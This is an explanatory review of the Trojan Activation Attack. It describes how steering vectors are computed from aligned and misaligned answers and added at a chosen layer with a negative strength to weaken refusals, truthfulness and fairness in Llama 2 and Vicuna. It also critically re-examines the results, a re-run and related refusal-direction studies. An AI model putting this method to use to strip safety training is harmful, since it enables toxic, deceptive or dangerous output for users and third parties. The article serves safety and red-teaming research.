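# Trojan Activation Attack: using steering vectors to break the safety training of language models

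## What is the Trojan Activation Attack, and how does it work?

The Trojan Activation Attack breaks a language model's safety training by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal computations while it runs. The attacker doesn't change the user's prompt or the model's trained parameters. Haoran Wang and Kai Shu introduced the method in *Backdoor Activation Attack* (2023) and tested it on chat models from two families, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They tried to undermine four behaviors that developers train into such models: truthful answers, clean language, even treatment of social groups, and refusal of harmful requests. The attack worked in most of the tests, by their own measures.

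Wang and Shu first submitted the preprint *Backdoor Activation Attack* on 15 November 2023 and revised it nine days later. They afterwards replaced "Backdoor" with "Trojan" in the title, and the final version appeared in October 2024 at CIKM, a computer science conference on information and knowledge management. They called the method Trojan Activation Attack, or TA², under both titles.

### Layers, activations and open weights

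A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. It processes the tokens through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama 2 model, and the numbers it computes inside these layers are called activations. Layers pass most information to each other through the residual stream, which holds a vector for each token. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network works on each token separately. Both steps read from the residual stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

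The layers build up the stream by addition, so an outsider with access to it can add a term too, and the layers above will process the sum as usual. A steering vector is a fixed vector that someone adds to the activations at a chosen layer to shift the model's behaviour. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, takes little computing power when used, and usually needs less data than further training.

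The attack undoes safety training. After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is toxic. To make Llama 2 Chat safer, Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, compared several answers to each prompt and picked the safest. Meta trained a second model to predict these choices and used its scores to train the chat model further. The resulting model refuses many requests, including some harmless ones.

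Llama 2 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. The attack depends on this white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's internals as well as its inputs. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's interface can send and receive text but can't add anything to the residual stream.

### Where the idea came from

The arithmetic comes from a technique called activation addition. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the activations at one layer. They multiplied this difference by a chosen number and added it to the activations while the model continued some unrelated text. The continuations became affectionate. With a vector built from the word "weddings" and added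 at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions by GPT-2-XL (a small model from 2019) mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it. Turner and colleagues wanted to control models' output, for example to make it less toxic, but the same arithmetic could also be used to make it worse.

Nina Rimsky (now Nina Panickssery) used activation engineering against safety training in "Red-teaming language models via activation engineering", a post that GreaterWrong dates to 26 August 2023. She had two other language models write several kinds of question, each with one answer that declined and one that complied. From these she computed a "refusal" vector and subtracted it from the activations of Llama-2-7b-chat, the smallest Llama 2 chat model. The model then answered questions that it normally refused, including some harmless ones. When asked whether it liked eating cereal, the unmodified model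 explained that an AI has no taste buds, while the steered model said it loved cereal. The vector therefore captured a broad habit of declining that included more than the refusal of dangerous requests.

Rimsky did this as a safety test. Testers can never try every prompt, and a model that behaves well on those they try may still misbehave on an unusual one. She argued that if a small internal change elicits a behaviour, the behaviour may also appear in deployment, where users supply inputs that nobody tested. A model that resists such changes would offer stronger assurance than one that only passes a list of prompts. A reader of the post pointed out that nobody knows how much adversarial prompting a vector of a given strength corresponds to. The argument also depends heavily on the change being small, because a large enough change can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce.

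Wang and Shu cite both works and use Rimsky's refusal data for an illustration. They added a procedure for choosing the layer, benchmark tests and a wider set of targets.

### From contrasting answers to a steering vector

The attacker begins with a set of prompts and, for each prompt, an aligned answer and a misaligned one. Running a model on the prompt together with each answer yields two sets of activations, a₊ for the aligned answer and a₋ for the misaligned one. The steering vector z is their average difference over all the prompts P:

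z = (1/|P|) Σ (a₊ − a₋)

Two answers to the same question differ in many ways besides their alignment, for example in length and choice of words. Differences that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel in the average, and whatever recurs in every pair remains. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use the same formula and take the average over hundreds of pairs for this reason. (The conference version of that paper, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), carries the lead author's earlier name.)

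The attacker then picks a layer and a number c, the intervention strength. While the model answers a user, the attack replaces the activation x at that layer with

x′ = x + c·z

and the computation carries on from there. Wang and Shu do not specify at which tokens they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every token after the user's prompt.

The geometry is easier to see in a toy model with two numbers per activation. Suppose two aligned answers give the activations (3,1) and (5,1), and the misaligned answers to the same prompts both give (1,2). The differences are (2,−1) and (4,−1), and their average is z = (3,−1). A new activation at (4,1) would lie midway between the two aligned ones.

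| Strength c | New activation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (7,0) | further from the misaligned answers than before |
| 0 | (4,1) | unchanged |
| −1 | (1,2) | exactly where the misaligned answers lie |
| −3 | (−5,4) | far from every activation in the example |

Only a negative strength c moves the model towards misalignment, because z, as defined, points from the misaligned answers to the aligned ones. Wang and Shu never state this. They write that multiplying by c amplifies the vector's contribution and that the result directs the model towards misaligned output, which is true of their equations only if c is negative. One of their illustrations confirms the vector's direction. They took the dot product of the steering vector with the model's ordinary activations, which is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction, and it was positive for the words "cannot" and "instead".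 In that passage they call it the refusal vector. With a positive c, the printed formulas would make the model more cautious. Either using a negative c or reversing the subtraction that defines z would fix this, and the experiments probably did one or the other. Panickssery and colleagues avoid the problem by stating that the coefficient can be positive or negative.

The last row of the table shows why stronger steering is not always better. The upper layers were trained on the kind of activations that real text produces, and (−5,4) resembles none of them, aligned or misaligned. A real model in that condition produces garbled text. The table also bears on Rimsky's argument. A steered activation at (1,2) is like those the model already has when it processes a misaligned answer, so it is at least plausible that some prompt could produce it. There is no such reason to think that a prompt could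 produce (−5,4).

### Who writes the misaligned answers?

In the general description of the attack, a teacher model without good safety training supplies the misaligned answer. Wang and Shu give the example of the base version of Llama-2-7b as teacher for its own chat version. In the experiments, they used existing answers where the datasets had them. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, comes with labelled correct and incorrect answers, and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, comes with the responses that an attacker would want. They used other models only for ToxiGen, which tests for toxic language about minority groups, and BOLD, which tests for bias, because neither dataset has labelled bad answers. They picked Llama-2-13b for ToxiGen and Falcon-7b for BOLD because of their poor published scores.

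Wang and Shu also describe a₋ as activations recorded from the teacher model itself. This cannot be literally true in every case, because Llama-2-13b has a longer residual-stream vector than the 7-billion-parameter chat models they attacked, and vectors of different lengths cannot be subtracted. Most likely, the teacher model only wrote the text, and the target model then processed both answers. This fits the caption of their overview diagram, where the teacher's response is used to generate the vector.

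When the two answers come from different models, the average difference reflects more than alignment. Falcon and Llama also differ in tone and in how much they write, and averaging does not remove these differences because they recur in every pair. The BOLD vector therefore probably captures, in part, the difference in style between the two models.

The format of the prompt affects how much of this gets into the vector. Wang and Shu used a freeform prompt, which asks the model to complete a request, and a choice prompt, which shows both answers, labelled (A) and (B), and asks the model to pick one. They expected the choice format to give better vectors because it concentrates the contrast in a single token, the letter. In the version that Panickssery and colleagues use, the two texts of a pair are identical up to the final letter, so their length and wording cannot differ. But the choice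 format adds its own confounder. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate by letter, whatever the letters stand for, so if the misaligned answer were always (B), the vector would partly encode the difference between A and B.

### Choosing the layer

To motivate their choice of layer, Wang and Shu plotted Llama-2-7b-chat's activations for refusing and complying answers in two dimensions, using a projection method called t-SNE. The two kinds of answer are mixed together at one layer and form separate clusters three layers later. (The caption describes the data as refusals and agreements, while an appendix mentions a dataset on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.) A layer where the clusters are far apart seems a good place to push activations from one to the other, so they select the layer with the greatest contrast between a₊ and a₋.

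For the contrast they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions p and q lie apart. With m as the average of the two distributions, it is

D(p,q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m)

The formula requires probabilities, which are never negative and add up to one. Activations can be negative, as in (−5,4), in which case the logarithm may not exist, and their sum can be anything. Some step must first convert them into a distribution, but Wang and Shu do not describe one.

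The omission matters because different conversions can select different layers. Suppose layer A has the mean activations of the toy example, (4,1) and (1,2), and layer B has (0.9,0.1) and (0.1,0.9). Dividing each vector by its sum, which works at least when all the numbers are positive, gives a divergence of about 0.12 for layer A and 0.37 for layer B, so layer B is selected. Applying the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, gives about 0.28 for layer A and 0.07 for layer B, so layer A is selected. Other conversions are possible, such as decoding the activations into next-token probabilities. Without knowing which conversion Wang and Shu used, nobody can reproduce their selection from the paper alone.

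The layer where two kinds of answer differ most may not be the layer where adding a vector changes the output most. Panickssery and colleagues measured the effect directly by steering at every layer in turn and scoring the answers to held-out questions. The clusters appeared about a third of the way up the model, and steering had its strongest effect a few layers later. The best layer also depends on the vector. Turner and colleagues generally found middle layers most effective, but their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of a 48-layer model. Wang and Shu present their search as automatic, with no need for manual analysis, but they restrict it to the middle layers in advance. This restriction is sensible, but it accounts for part of the layer selection that they credit to the divergence.

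### Choosing the strength, and the claim of no optimization

The intervention must be strong enough to change the targeted behaviour, but not so strong that the text becomes incoherent. Wang and Shu choose the strength by grid search, trying values between a lower and an upper limit that they set by hand. They judge each value by its effect on the behaviour and by the perplexity of the output, a rough test of fluency that measures how improbable the text is according to a language model. They say they have no theoretical argument for the best value.

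Other researchers found the same trade-off. Panickssery and colleagues first tried a wide range of multipliers, then narrowed it because both human readers and GPT-4 judged that the larger ones made the text worse. More than two years after the attack first appeared, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) still describes the usual way of choosing the strength as ad hoc tuning.

This fits poorly with one of the method's selling points. The abstract mentions earlier success in steering models "without the need for optimization", which echoes the first title of Turner and colleagues' paper, *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*. Turner and colleagues meant that they find the vector without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. They too ran a grid search over layers and strengths.

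The claim that the attack needs no optimization is true of the vector's direction, which takes one subtraction and one average to compute. The attacker needs only enough memory to run the model, whereas an attack that uses gradients to search for a hostile prompt also has to store those gradients. But Wang and Shu do optimize the vector's strength, a single number, by looking for the value that maximizes both text quality and effect, so "no gradient-based optimization" would have been accurate. This search also takes compute, since the model has to write a new set of answers for every value tried. Ten values on 500 prompts would mean generating and scoring 5,000 answers. Wang and Shu report how long it takes to generate the vectors, but not how long this search takes. An attacker might not have to repeat it often, since Turner and colleagues found their settings stable from one use to the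 next. However, they worked with topics and sentiment, and Wang and Shu do not report whether a strength tuned for one target works for another.

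## What did the original experiments find?

In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2024) tested two chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat and the 7B (7-billion-parameter) version of Vicuna 1.5, with and without a steering vector. Vicuna 1.5 is a Llama 2 model that academic researchers trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and Shu write that they also used 13B models in the main experiments, but their main results table includes only the 7B models.

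Trojan Activation Attack ran every test with both freeform and choice prompts. Even without steering, the models scored differently in the two formats, so the format must have applied to the test prompts as well as to the examples used to create the vector. This makes the choice results harder to interpret, because the prompt already contains the bad answer.

### Datasets and scoring

Wang and Shu measured truthfulness on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers, one for truth and the other for informativeness, and the main score is the share of answers that pass both. The informativeness check is needed because a model can avoid every falsehood by giving uninformative answers.

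Trojan Activation Attack tested toxicity on 700 examples from ToxiGen, which covers 13 minority groups. Answers containing a phrase such as "I apologize" or "offensive content" counted as refusals, and a classifier called HateBERT labelled the rest as toxic or not.

BOLD consists of sentence openings from English Wikipedia for a model to continue. Wang and Shu sampled 120 openings from each of its five domains (profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology) and scored the continuations with VADER, a rule-based tool that rates sentiment from −1 to 1. According to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), BOLD's creators also supplied measures of toxicity, gender polarity and regard for the group described. Wang and Shu report only sentiment and refusals.

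On AdvBench, Wang and Shu measured only the refusal rate, again by matching key phrases. They give the dataset's size as 500, but all eight of their AdvBench figures fit 520 requests. With 500 requests, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2, and 75.58% is not. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark whose team later re-ran the attack, also gives the size as 500 but then splits the set into 400 and 120, which add up to 520. This error is harmless. The BOLD figures are more puzzling, because 600 prompts cannot produce a refusal rate of 0.45%. Two refusals would be 0.33% and three would be 0.50%, so the BOLD sample must have differed from the one that Wang and Shu describe.

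The table gives their results before and after the attack. All figures are percentages except sentiment.

| Measure | Llama 2, freeform | Vicuna, freeform | Llama 2, choice | Vicuna, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 65.48 → 55.32 | 29.38 → 25.21 | 65.12 → 54.10 | 25.21 → 7.83 |
| TruthfulQA: true | 89.84 → 82.62 | 79.56 → 66.59 | 91.80 → 79.31 | 64.63 → 99.27 |
| TruthfulQA: informative | 73.93 → 69.89 | 46.63 → 41.62 | 72.09 → 71.48 | 55.20 → 7.96 |
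| ToxiGen: refusals | 97.29 → 17.00 | 62.71 → 2.71 | 91.14 → 3.00 | 86.14 → 77.86 |
| ToxiGen: toxic | 2.71 → 83.00 | 35.29 → 94.43 | 7.71 → 93.00 | 12.86 → 20.57 |
| BOLD: refusals | 3.18 → 0.45 | 46.59 → 0.00 | 9.09 → 15.23 | 85.80 → 64.55 |
| BOLD: mean sentiment | 0.669 → 0.232 | 0.331 → 0.168 | 0.693 → 0.684 | 0.074 → 0.149 |
| AdvBench: refusals | 75.58 → 48.27 | 81.92 → 1.73 | 75.96 → 23.08 | 95.58 → 54.42 |

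### Truthfulness

The share of answers that were both true and informative fell in all four setups, by 10.68 percentage points on average. On Llama 2, the attack worked roughly as intended. With choice prompts, for example, the share of true answers fell by about 12 points while informativeness hardly changed.

Vicuna's largest drop, from 25.21% to 7.83%, has a different cause. After the attack, the judge rated 99.27% of Vicuna's answers as true, up from 64.63%, but only 7.96% as informative. The answers were rarely false because most of them said almost nothing. Wang and Shu aim to reduce informativeness as well as truth, so this counts as a success by their definition, but it would not help an attacker who wanted to spread misinformation.

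Trojan Activation Attack cites this drop as evidence that Llama 2 is more robust than Vicuna, probably because of better training. The freeform results suggest the opposite, since Llama 2 lost 10.16 points and Vicuna only 4.17. Switching from freeform to choice prompts lowered Vicuna's score by the same 4.17 points without the attack, from 29.38% to 25.21%.

Wang and Shu compare the average drop with the gap between the 70B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, which they say scored 50.18% and 41.86%. But those are the scores of the base models, before any chat training, according to Meta's report, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The chat models scored 64.14% and 62.18%. The attack's average effect is therefore more than five times the gap between the two chat models, which is larger than Wang and Shu's comparison suggests.

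### Toxicity

The most dramatic-looking results are on ToxiGen, where the attack cut Llama 2's refusals of freeform prompts from 97.29% to 17.00% and raised its toxic answers from 2.71% to 83.00%. The two measures give the same information, because the classifier labelled every answer that wasn't a refusal as toxic. The untouched model refused 681 of the 700 prompts and gave 19 toxic answers, while the attacked model refused 119 and gave 581 toxic answers.

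In the other setups, too, at most 4% of answers were neither refusals nor toxic. The attack made the models refuse less often, but there is little sign that it made the answers they did give more toxic, because the classifier already labeled nearly all such answers toxic before the attack.

This is odd, because when Touvron and colleagues ran ToxiGen on the Llama 2 base models, which have no safety training, only 21% to 26% of the answers were toxic. Perhaps Wang and Shu's prompts were more provocative, or perhaps HateBERT flagged answers for repeating offensive statements from the prompts. Without a sample of answers labelled by people, the refusal rate is safer to rely on.

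Even the refusal rate is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether disclaimers counted as refusals. The attacked models often opened a toxic answer with a phrase such as "I'm just an AI". Wang and Shu write that they "do not exclude" such phrases from the list of refusal signals because the models went on to produce toxic text anyway, but that would be a reason to exclude them. If the phrases stayed on the list, some toxic answers counted as refusals and the attack worked better than the table suggests.

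The average also obscures how little the attack affected Vicuna with choice prompts. Vicuna still refused 77.86% of the time, only about 8 points less than before the attack, while Llama 2's refusals fell from 91.14% to 3.00% in the same format. Results also varied between minority groups. With freeform prompts, Llama 2's refusals fell from 100% to zero for prompts about Asian people, but only from 92% to 38% for prompts about Latinos. Each group had only about 50 prompts. Wang and Shu suspect that imbalanced training data caused the variation, but they do not test this.

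### Bias

In Wang and Shu's table of BOLD results, the attack with choice prompts raised Llama 2's refusals from 9.09% to 15.23% and barely changed its mean sentiment (0.693 to 0.684). With the same prompts, it lowered Vicuna's refusals but raised its sentiment. The Llama 2 result contradicts their summary, which says the attack lowered both refusals and sentiment in every setup except Vicuna with choice prompts.

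Most BOLD prompts are harmless, so refusing fewer of them would make the model more useful and would not be a safety failure. For example, the unmodified model declined to continue a sentence about the actress Lainie Kazan, apparently out of concern for her privacy.

A more basic problem, which Wang and Shu acknowledge, is that mean sentiment does not measure bias. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for each of two groups. If both scores fall to 0.2, the mean drops sharply even though the model still treats the groups alike. If one score instead rises to 1.0 and the other falls to 0.6, the mean stays at 0.8 even though the groups now differ by 0.4. Wang and Shu say they want to create such imbalances but report the mean "for the sake of brevity".

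Their appendix-style tables of group scores, which cover the freeform prompts, make it possible to check for imbalance directly. Llama 2 originally scored 0.887 for Islam and 0.751 for Judaism, a gap of 0.136. After the attack the scores were 0.262 and −0.038, so the gap had grown to 0.300. *VLBiasBench* (2024), a bias benchmark for models that process images as well as text, uses the range of sentiment scores across groups. Applying the same idea here, the difference between the highest and lowest group changed as follows:

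| Domain | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 0.035 → 0.093 | 0.039 → 0.179 |
| Religion (5 groups) | 0.207 → 0.406 | 0.354 → 0.196 |
| Political ideology (12 groups) | 0.898 → 1.323 | 0.806 → 0.828 |
| Profession (16 groups) | 0.562 → 0.871 | 0.978 → 0.341 |

For Llama 2, the range of group scores widened in all four domains, which is better evidence that the attack induced bias than the mean that Wang and Shu feature. For Vicuna, the range narrowed for religion and profession, so on this measure the attack made the model more even-handed in those domains. Wang and Shu publish no group scores for choice prompts or for the fifth domain, race.

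These ranges are rough because, with 120 prompts per domain, each profession would have only seven or eight, and a single odd answer could shift the highest or lowest score. Small gaps can also depend on the scoring tool. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports that GPT-2's continuations of BOLD prompts were slightly more favourable to women when scored with VADER, and slightly less favourable to them when scored with another sentiment analyser. This could affect the gender gaps in the table most. Wang and Shu's text and bar chart also show sentiment towards American actresses rising under the attack, but their table shows it falling from 0.654 to 0.119 for the same model and prompt format.

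### Harmful requests

On AdvBench, the attack reduced refusals in every setup. With freeform prompts, Vicuna's refusal rate fell from 81.92% to 1.73% (9 of 520 requests), while Llama 2's fell only from 75.58% to 48.27%. With choice prompts, Llama 2 ended with the lower rate, 23.08% compared with Vicuna's 54.42%.

A response without a refusal phrase may still be unhelpful, as Wang and Shu acknowledge. When they asked the attacked model for code to compose spam emails, it wrote some, but the code was evidently of poor quality. They suggest that the steering vector may reduce the model's usefulness in general, but they do not measure how often the model complied with a request and gave a poor answer.

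Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found the same thing in attacks that work through the prompt. Attacks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable, and existing scoring methods overstated their success compared with human judgment. In their alternative, StrongREJECT, a language model grades each answer. Under the grading prompt, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), it judges whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5. A vague or broken answer would score badly, whereas Wang and Shu's method counts it as a success.

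Phrase matching can err in both directions. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) points out that it misses refusals in unusual wording and counts answers as refusals when they include a refusal phrase but then comply. Missed refusals may matter more in practice. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the attack success rate for one small Llama model on AdvBench was 68.7% when judged by the answer's opening words and 39.9% when judged by GPT-4o.

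Wang and Shu's phrase list may have missed some of Llama 2's refusals even before the attack. By their count, untouched Llama 2 refused less often than untouched Vicuna, but Meta's human raters had found that an earlier version of Vicuna broke safety guidelines more often than Llama 2's chat models. If many refusals went uncounted, the true refusal rate before the attack was higher than 75.58%. The size of the drop would also be uncertain, because the attack may have changed how the model words its refusals.

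### Comparison with attacks through the prompt

Wang and Shu compare their freeform results with three methods that use gradients to search for hostile prompt text. The best known, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), looks for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when the string is added to the end of a harmful request. On Llama 2, GCG did much better than the steering attack, with a refusal rate of 16% against 48.27%. On Vicuna, the steering attack did slightly better, with 1.73% against 2%. The refusal rates for AutoPrompt were 65% on Llama 2 and 4% on Vicuna, and those for PEZ, the weakest method, were 99% and 97%.

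The 99% should make a reader suspicious, because the untouched Llama 2 refused only 75.58%. Taken at face value, PEZ made the model a good deal safer. The likelier explanation is that the numbers measure different things. They match the success rates in Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, subtracted from 100%, so Wang and Shu almost certainly took them from there and did not run the attacks themselves. (For AutoPrompt on Vicuna they seem to have picked the wrong column, the success rate on the 25 requests used to develop the attack. On new requests it left 2%.)

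Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the task, which sometimes took human judgment. PEZ's 99% is therefore a failure rate that includes useless answers as well as refusals. Wang and Shu treat failure rates as equivalent to refusal rates, which favours their own method, because a useless answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success for steering but a failure for GCG. GCG's actual lead on Llama 2 is therefore probably larger than 32 points. On Vicuna, the difference between 9 refusals in 520 and 2 failures in 100 would be far too small to rank the methods even if the scoring were the same.

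Wang and Shu's own results cast doubt on their explanation for why steering did poorly on Llama 2. They suspect that the misaligned examples were so offensive, and so far from the model's normal output, that the vector could not move the model that far. However, the responses that come with AdvBench are only affirmative openings such as "Sure, here's". With choice prompts, where they say they used these responses, Llama 2's refusals fell to 23.08%.

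### Larger models and computing time

Wang and Shu repeated the TruthfulQA test on Llama 2 chat models of three sizes. With freeform prompts, the share of true and informative answers fell by 10.16 points for the 7B model, 11.03 for the 13B and 9.98 for the 70B. With choice prompts the drops were 11.02, 10.34 and 11.56. The 70B model was no harder to attack than the 7B, at least on this dataset. They did not repeat the other three tests, so it's unclear whether refusals in the larger models are equally fragile. They also don't score truth and informativeness separately, so it's unclear whether the larger models told more falsehoods or just said less, as Vicuna did.

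The reported computing times contradict each other. The table lists 4:25 for generating a vector from freeform prompts with the 7B model and 1:44:46 with the 70B, presumably about four and a half minutes and one and three-quarter hours. The text gives about an hour and a half for the same step with the 7B model and 74 hours and 51 minutes with the 70B. These times are about 20 and 43 times those in the table, so a simple mix-up of units cannot explain both. Wang and Shu used two kinds of graphics card, but a change of card would hardly slow the work this much.

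Trojan Activation Attack reports that GCG needs about three hours to find a suffix for a single prompt. This overstates the advantage of steering vectors, because a GCG suffix can also be reused on many prompts. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests and used it on 100 others, with 84% success on Llama 2.

### Two missing controls

Wang and Shu do not report setting any prompts aside for testing. They seem to have set none aside, since their percentages are consistent with scoring all 817 TruthfulQA questions and all 520 AdvBench requests, and their formula for the vector averages over all prompts in the dataset. The vector that made Llama 2 less truthful was thus probably built from right and wrong answers to the same questions used to test it. No single pair of answers can have mattered much, because each contributes only 1/817 of the average. But questions from one dataset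 share topics and phrasing, and the vector may depend on them. Wang and Shu also seem to have chosen the intervention strength on the same prompts, which would inflate the results slightly. Testing their claim that the attack works "regardless of input prompt" would have required new prompts, ideally from another dataset.

Wang and Shu also report no control with a random vector of the same length added at the same layer, which would push the activations just as hard but in no meaningful direction. Without that control, readers can't tell how much of each effect comes from the direction that the contrasting answers define and how much from disturbing the model. This matters because a model disturbed enough to produce garbled text would count as successfully attacked on most of these measures. Garbled text is uninformative, has a sentiment score near zero and contains no refusal phrases. Only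 ToxiGen's classifier might have distinguished it from real misbehaviour, and that classifier labelled almost everything toxic. Wang and Shu measured perplexity when they chose the intervention strength but didn't publish the values, which would have given at least a rough idea of how coherent the attacked models still were.

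## Do later studies confirm and explain the results?

Later studies confirm that adding a vector to a model's activations can weaken its refusals. They also show that the measured effect depends heavily on the prompt format and the scoring, and that vectors with no harmful purpose can have a similar effect. In the most direct check, the *BackdoorLLM* team ran Wang and Shu's published code on Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna, and on two models that the original refusal tests did not cover, Llama-2-13B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

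### A re-run with the original code

The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench before and after the attack, in percent. The original column is 100% minus the refusal rates that Wang and Shu reported.

| Model and prompt format | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, freeform | 24.42 → 51.73 | 24.42 → 51.15 |
| Llama-2-7B, choice | 24.04 → 76.92 | 24.04 → 67.50 |
| Vicuna-7B, freeform | 18.08 → 98.27 | 19.23 → 70.19 |
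| Vicuna-7B, choice | 4.42 → 45.58 | 5.19 → 71.92 |
| Llama-2-13B, freeform | not tested | 28.27 → 25.38 |
| Llama-2-13B, choice | not tested | 25.19 → 98.46 |
| Llama-3-8B, freeform | not tested | 68.27 → 67.69 |
| Llama-3-8B, choice | not tested | 67.69 → 94.62 |

For Llama-2-7B with freeform prompts, the re-run came within three requests of the original result. The Vicuna results differed much more, even though the model and code were the same. With freeform prompts the attack was weaker than in the original, and with choice prompts it was stronger.

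"Attack success" here almost certainly means an answer without a refusal phrase, as it did for Wang and Shu. *BackdoorLLM* does not say how it scored these answers, but its figures for the untouched Llama-2-7B are identical to Wang and Shu's, which would be very unlikely under a different scoring method.

The re-run also seems to lack a separate test set, as the original did. The team says it used 400 AdvBench requests to build the vector and 120 to test it, but every figure in the table fits a test on 520 requests, and most cannot come from 120. The re-run is more helpful on the sign of the intervention strength, because the team searched only negative values, as Wang and Shu's formulas require.

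On ToxiGen, the attack raised the percentage of freeform answers that were toxic in all four models, for example from 17.29% to 82.86% for Llama-2-7B. With choice prompts, it lowered the percentage for Llama-3-8B from 95.57% to 80.71%.

The team's "bias" score is easy to misread because it is probably just the share of answers without a refusal. Vicuna's two scores with choice prompts, 14.32% and 34.55%, are within a percentage point of the shares of BOLD prompts that it did not refuse in the original experiments. The team reports that the attack raised Vicuna's score with freeform prompts from 64.89% to 99.77% and suggests that the attack may reinforce existing biases. But an untouched Llama-3-8B scores 99.55% because it rarely declines to continue a sentence from Wikipedia. All of these scores are possible with a sample of 880 prompts, as are Wang and Shu's BOLD refusal rates, including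 the 0.45% that is impossible with 600.

### Are more capable models harder to attack?

*BackdoorLLM* concludes that the attack "is ineffective at jailbreaking higher-capacity LLMs", based on a slight fall in success for Llama-2-13B on freeform prompts. But the paper contrasts this with the 7B models' results on choice prompts. On choice prompts, Llama-2-13B reached 98.46% and Llama-3-8B 94.62%, the two highest success rates in the re-run. The re-run therefore shows that success depends strongly on the combination of model and prompt format, and that the more capable models do not generally resist the attack.

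The freeform failure on Llama-2-13B still needs an explanation. The team picked the most successful steering strength that kept perplexity below a limit, so apparently none of the strengths it tried within that limit worked. It also found that no single strength was best across models and targets, so an attacker cannot simply reuse a setting on a new model. The search for the best strength took considerable computing power.

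The choice results are also somewhat suspect, because a bare "(B)" contains no refusal phrase and would count as a success whether or not the model wrote anything harmful.

### Why does untouched Llama 3 seem to comply so often?

In the re-run, Llama-3-8B complied with 68% of harmful requests before any attack. Other tests of the same model make this hard to believe. In another *BackdoorLLM* experiment, the rate for the unattacked model was 34%. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and found a rate of 2%, using a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers.

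Phrase matching probably explains most of the gap. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) lists the most frequent tokens in the refusals of Llama 3.1, a close relative. The list includes the pieces of "can't", "fulfill" and "request" but not "sorry", which is on the list for Qwen2.5. Phrases that suited Llama 2's apologies could easily miss a refusal such as "I can't fulfill that request". This is an inference from other tests, since the paper does not include the scored answers.

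If it is right, we can learn very little from the freeform result for Llama-3-8B, because a model could switch from refusals that weren't counted to harmful answers without any change in its score.

### A direction for refusal

According to Wang and Shu, the attack works because the vector moves the model towards misaligned answers in general. The vector might instead suppress refusal in particular, or it might disturb the model as a whole, and refusal is one of the first behaviours to fail.

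The evidence on refusal in particular comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed the difference between each chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

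This fits much of what Wang and Shu found. Their AdvBench vector contrasts safe answers with openings that agree to a harmful request, so it probably lies close to a refusal direction. On ToxiGen, nearly all of the increase in toxic answers came from a drop in refusals. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama 2's answers became less truthful while their informativeness stayed about the same or fell. Fewer refusals alone should have made the answers more informative, so the vector must have changed something besides refusal.

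Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines eleven kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper suggests that the different kinds share a core of features, while other features affect the style of the refusal.

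### What do random vectors do?

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) ran the control missing from the original experiments. They added random vectors to several recent open-weight models and asked the models to answer the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe, so they did not inflate the rate of harmful compliance. That rate rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the prompt. It averaged 17% for Llama-3-8B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B over 1,000 vectors and all 100 requests.

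The abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives a lower range, 1–13%. It also calls vectors for harmless concepts and random vectors comparable, whereas the preprint reported that the former were 2 to 4 percentage points more damaging.

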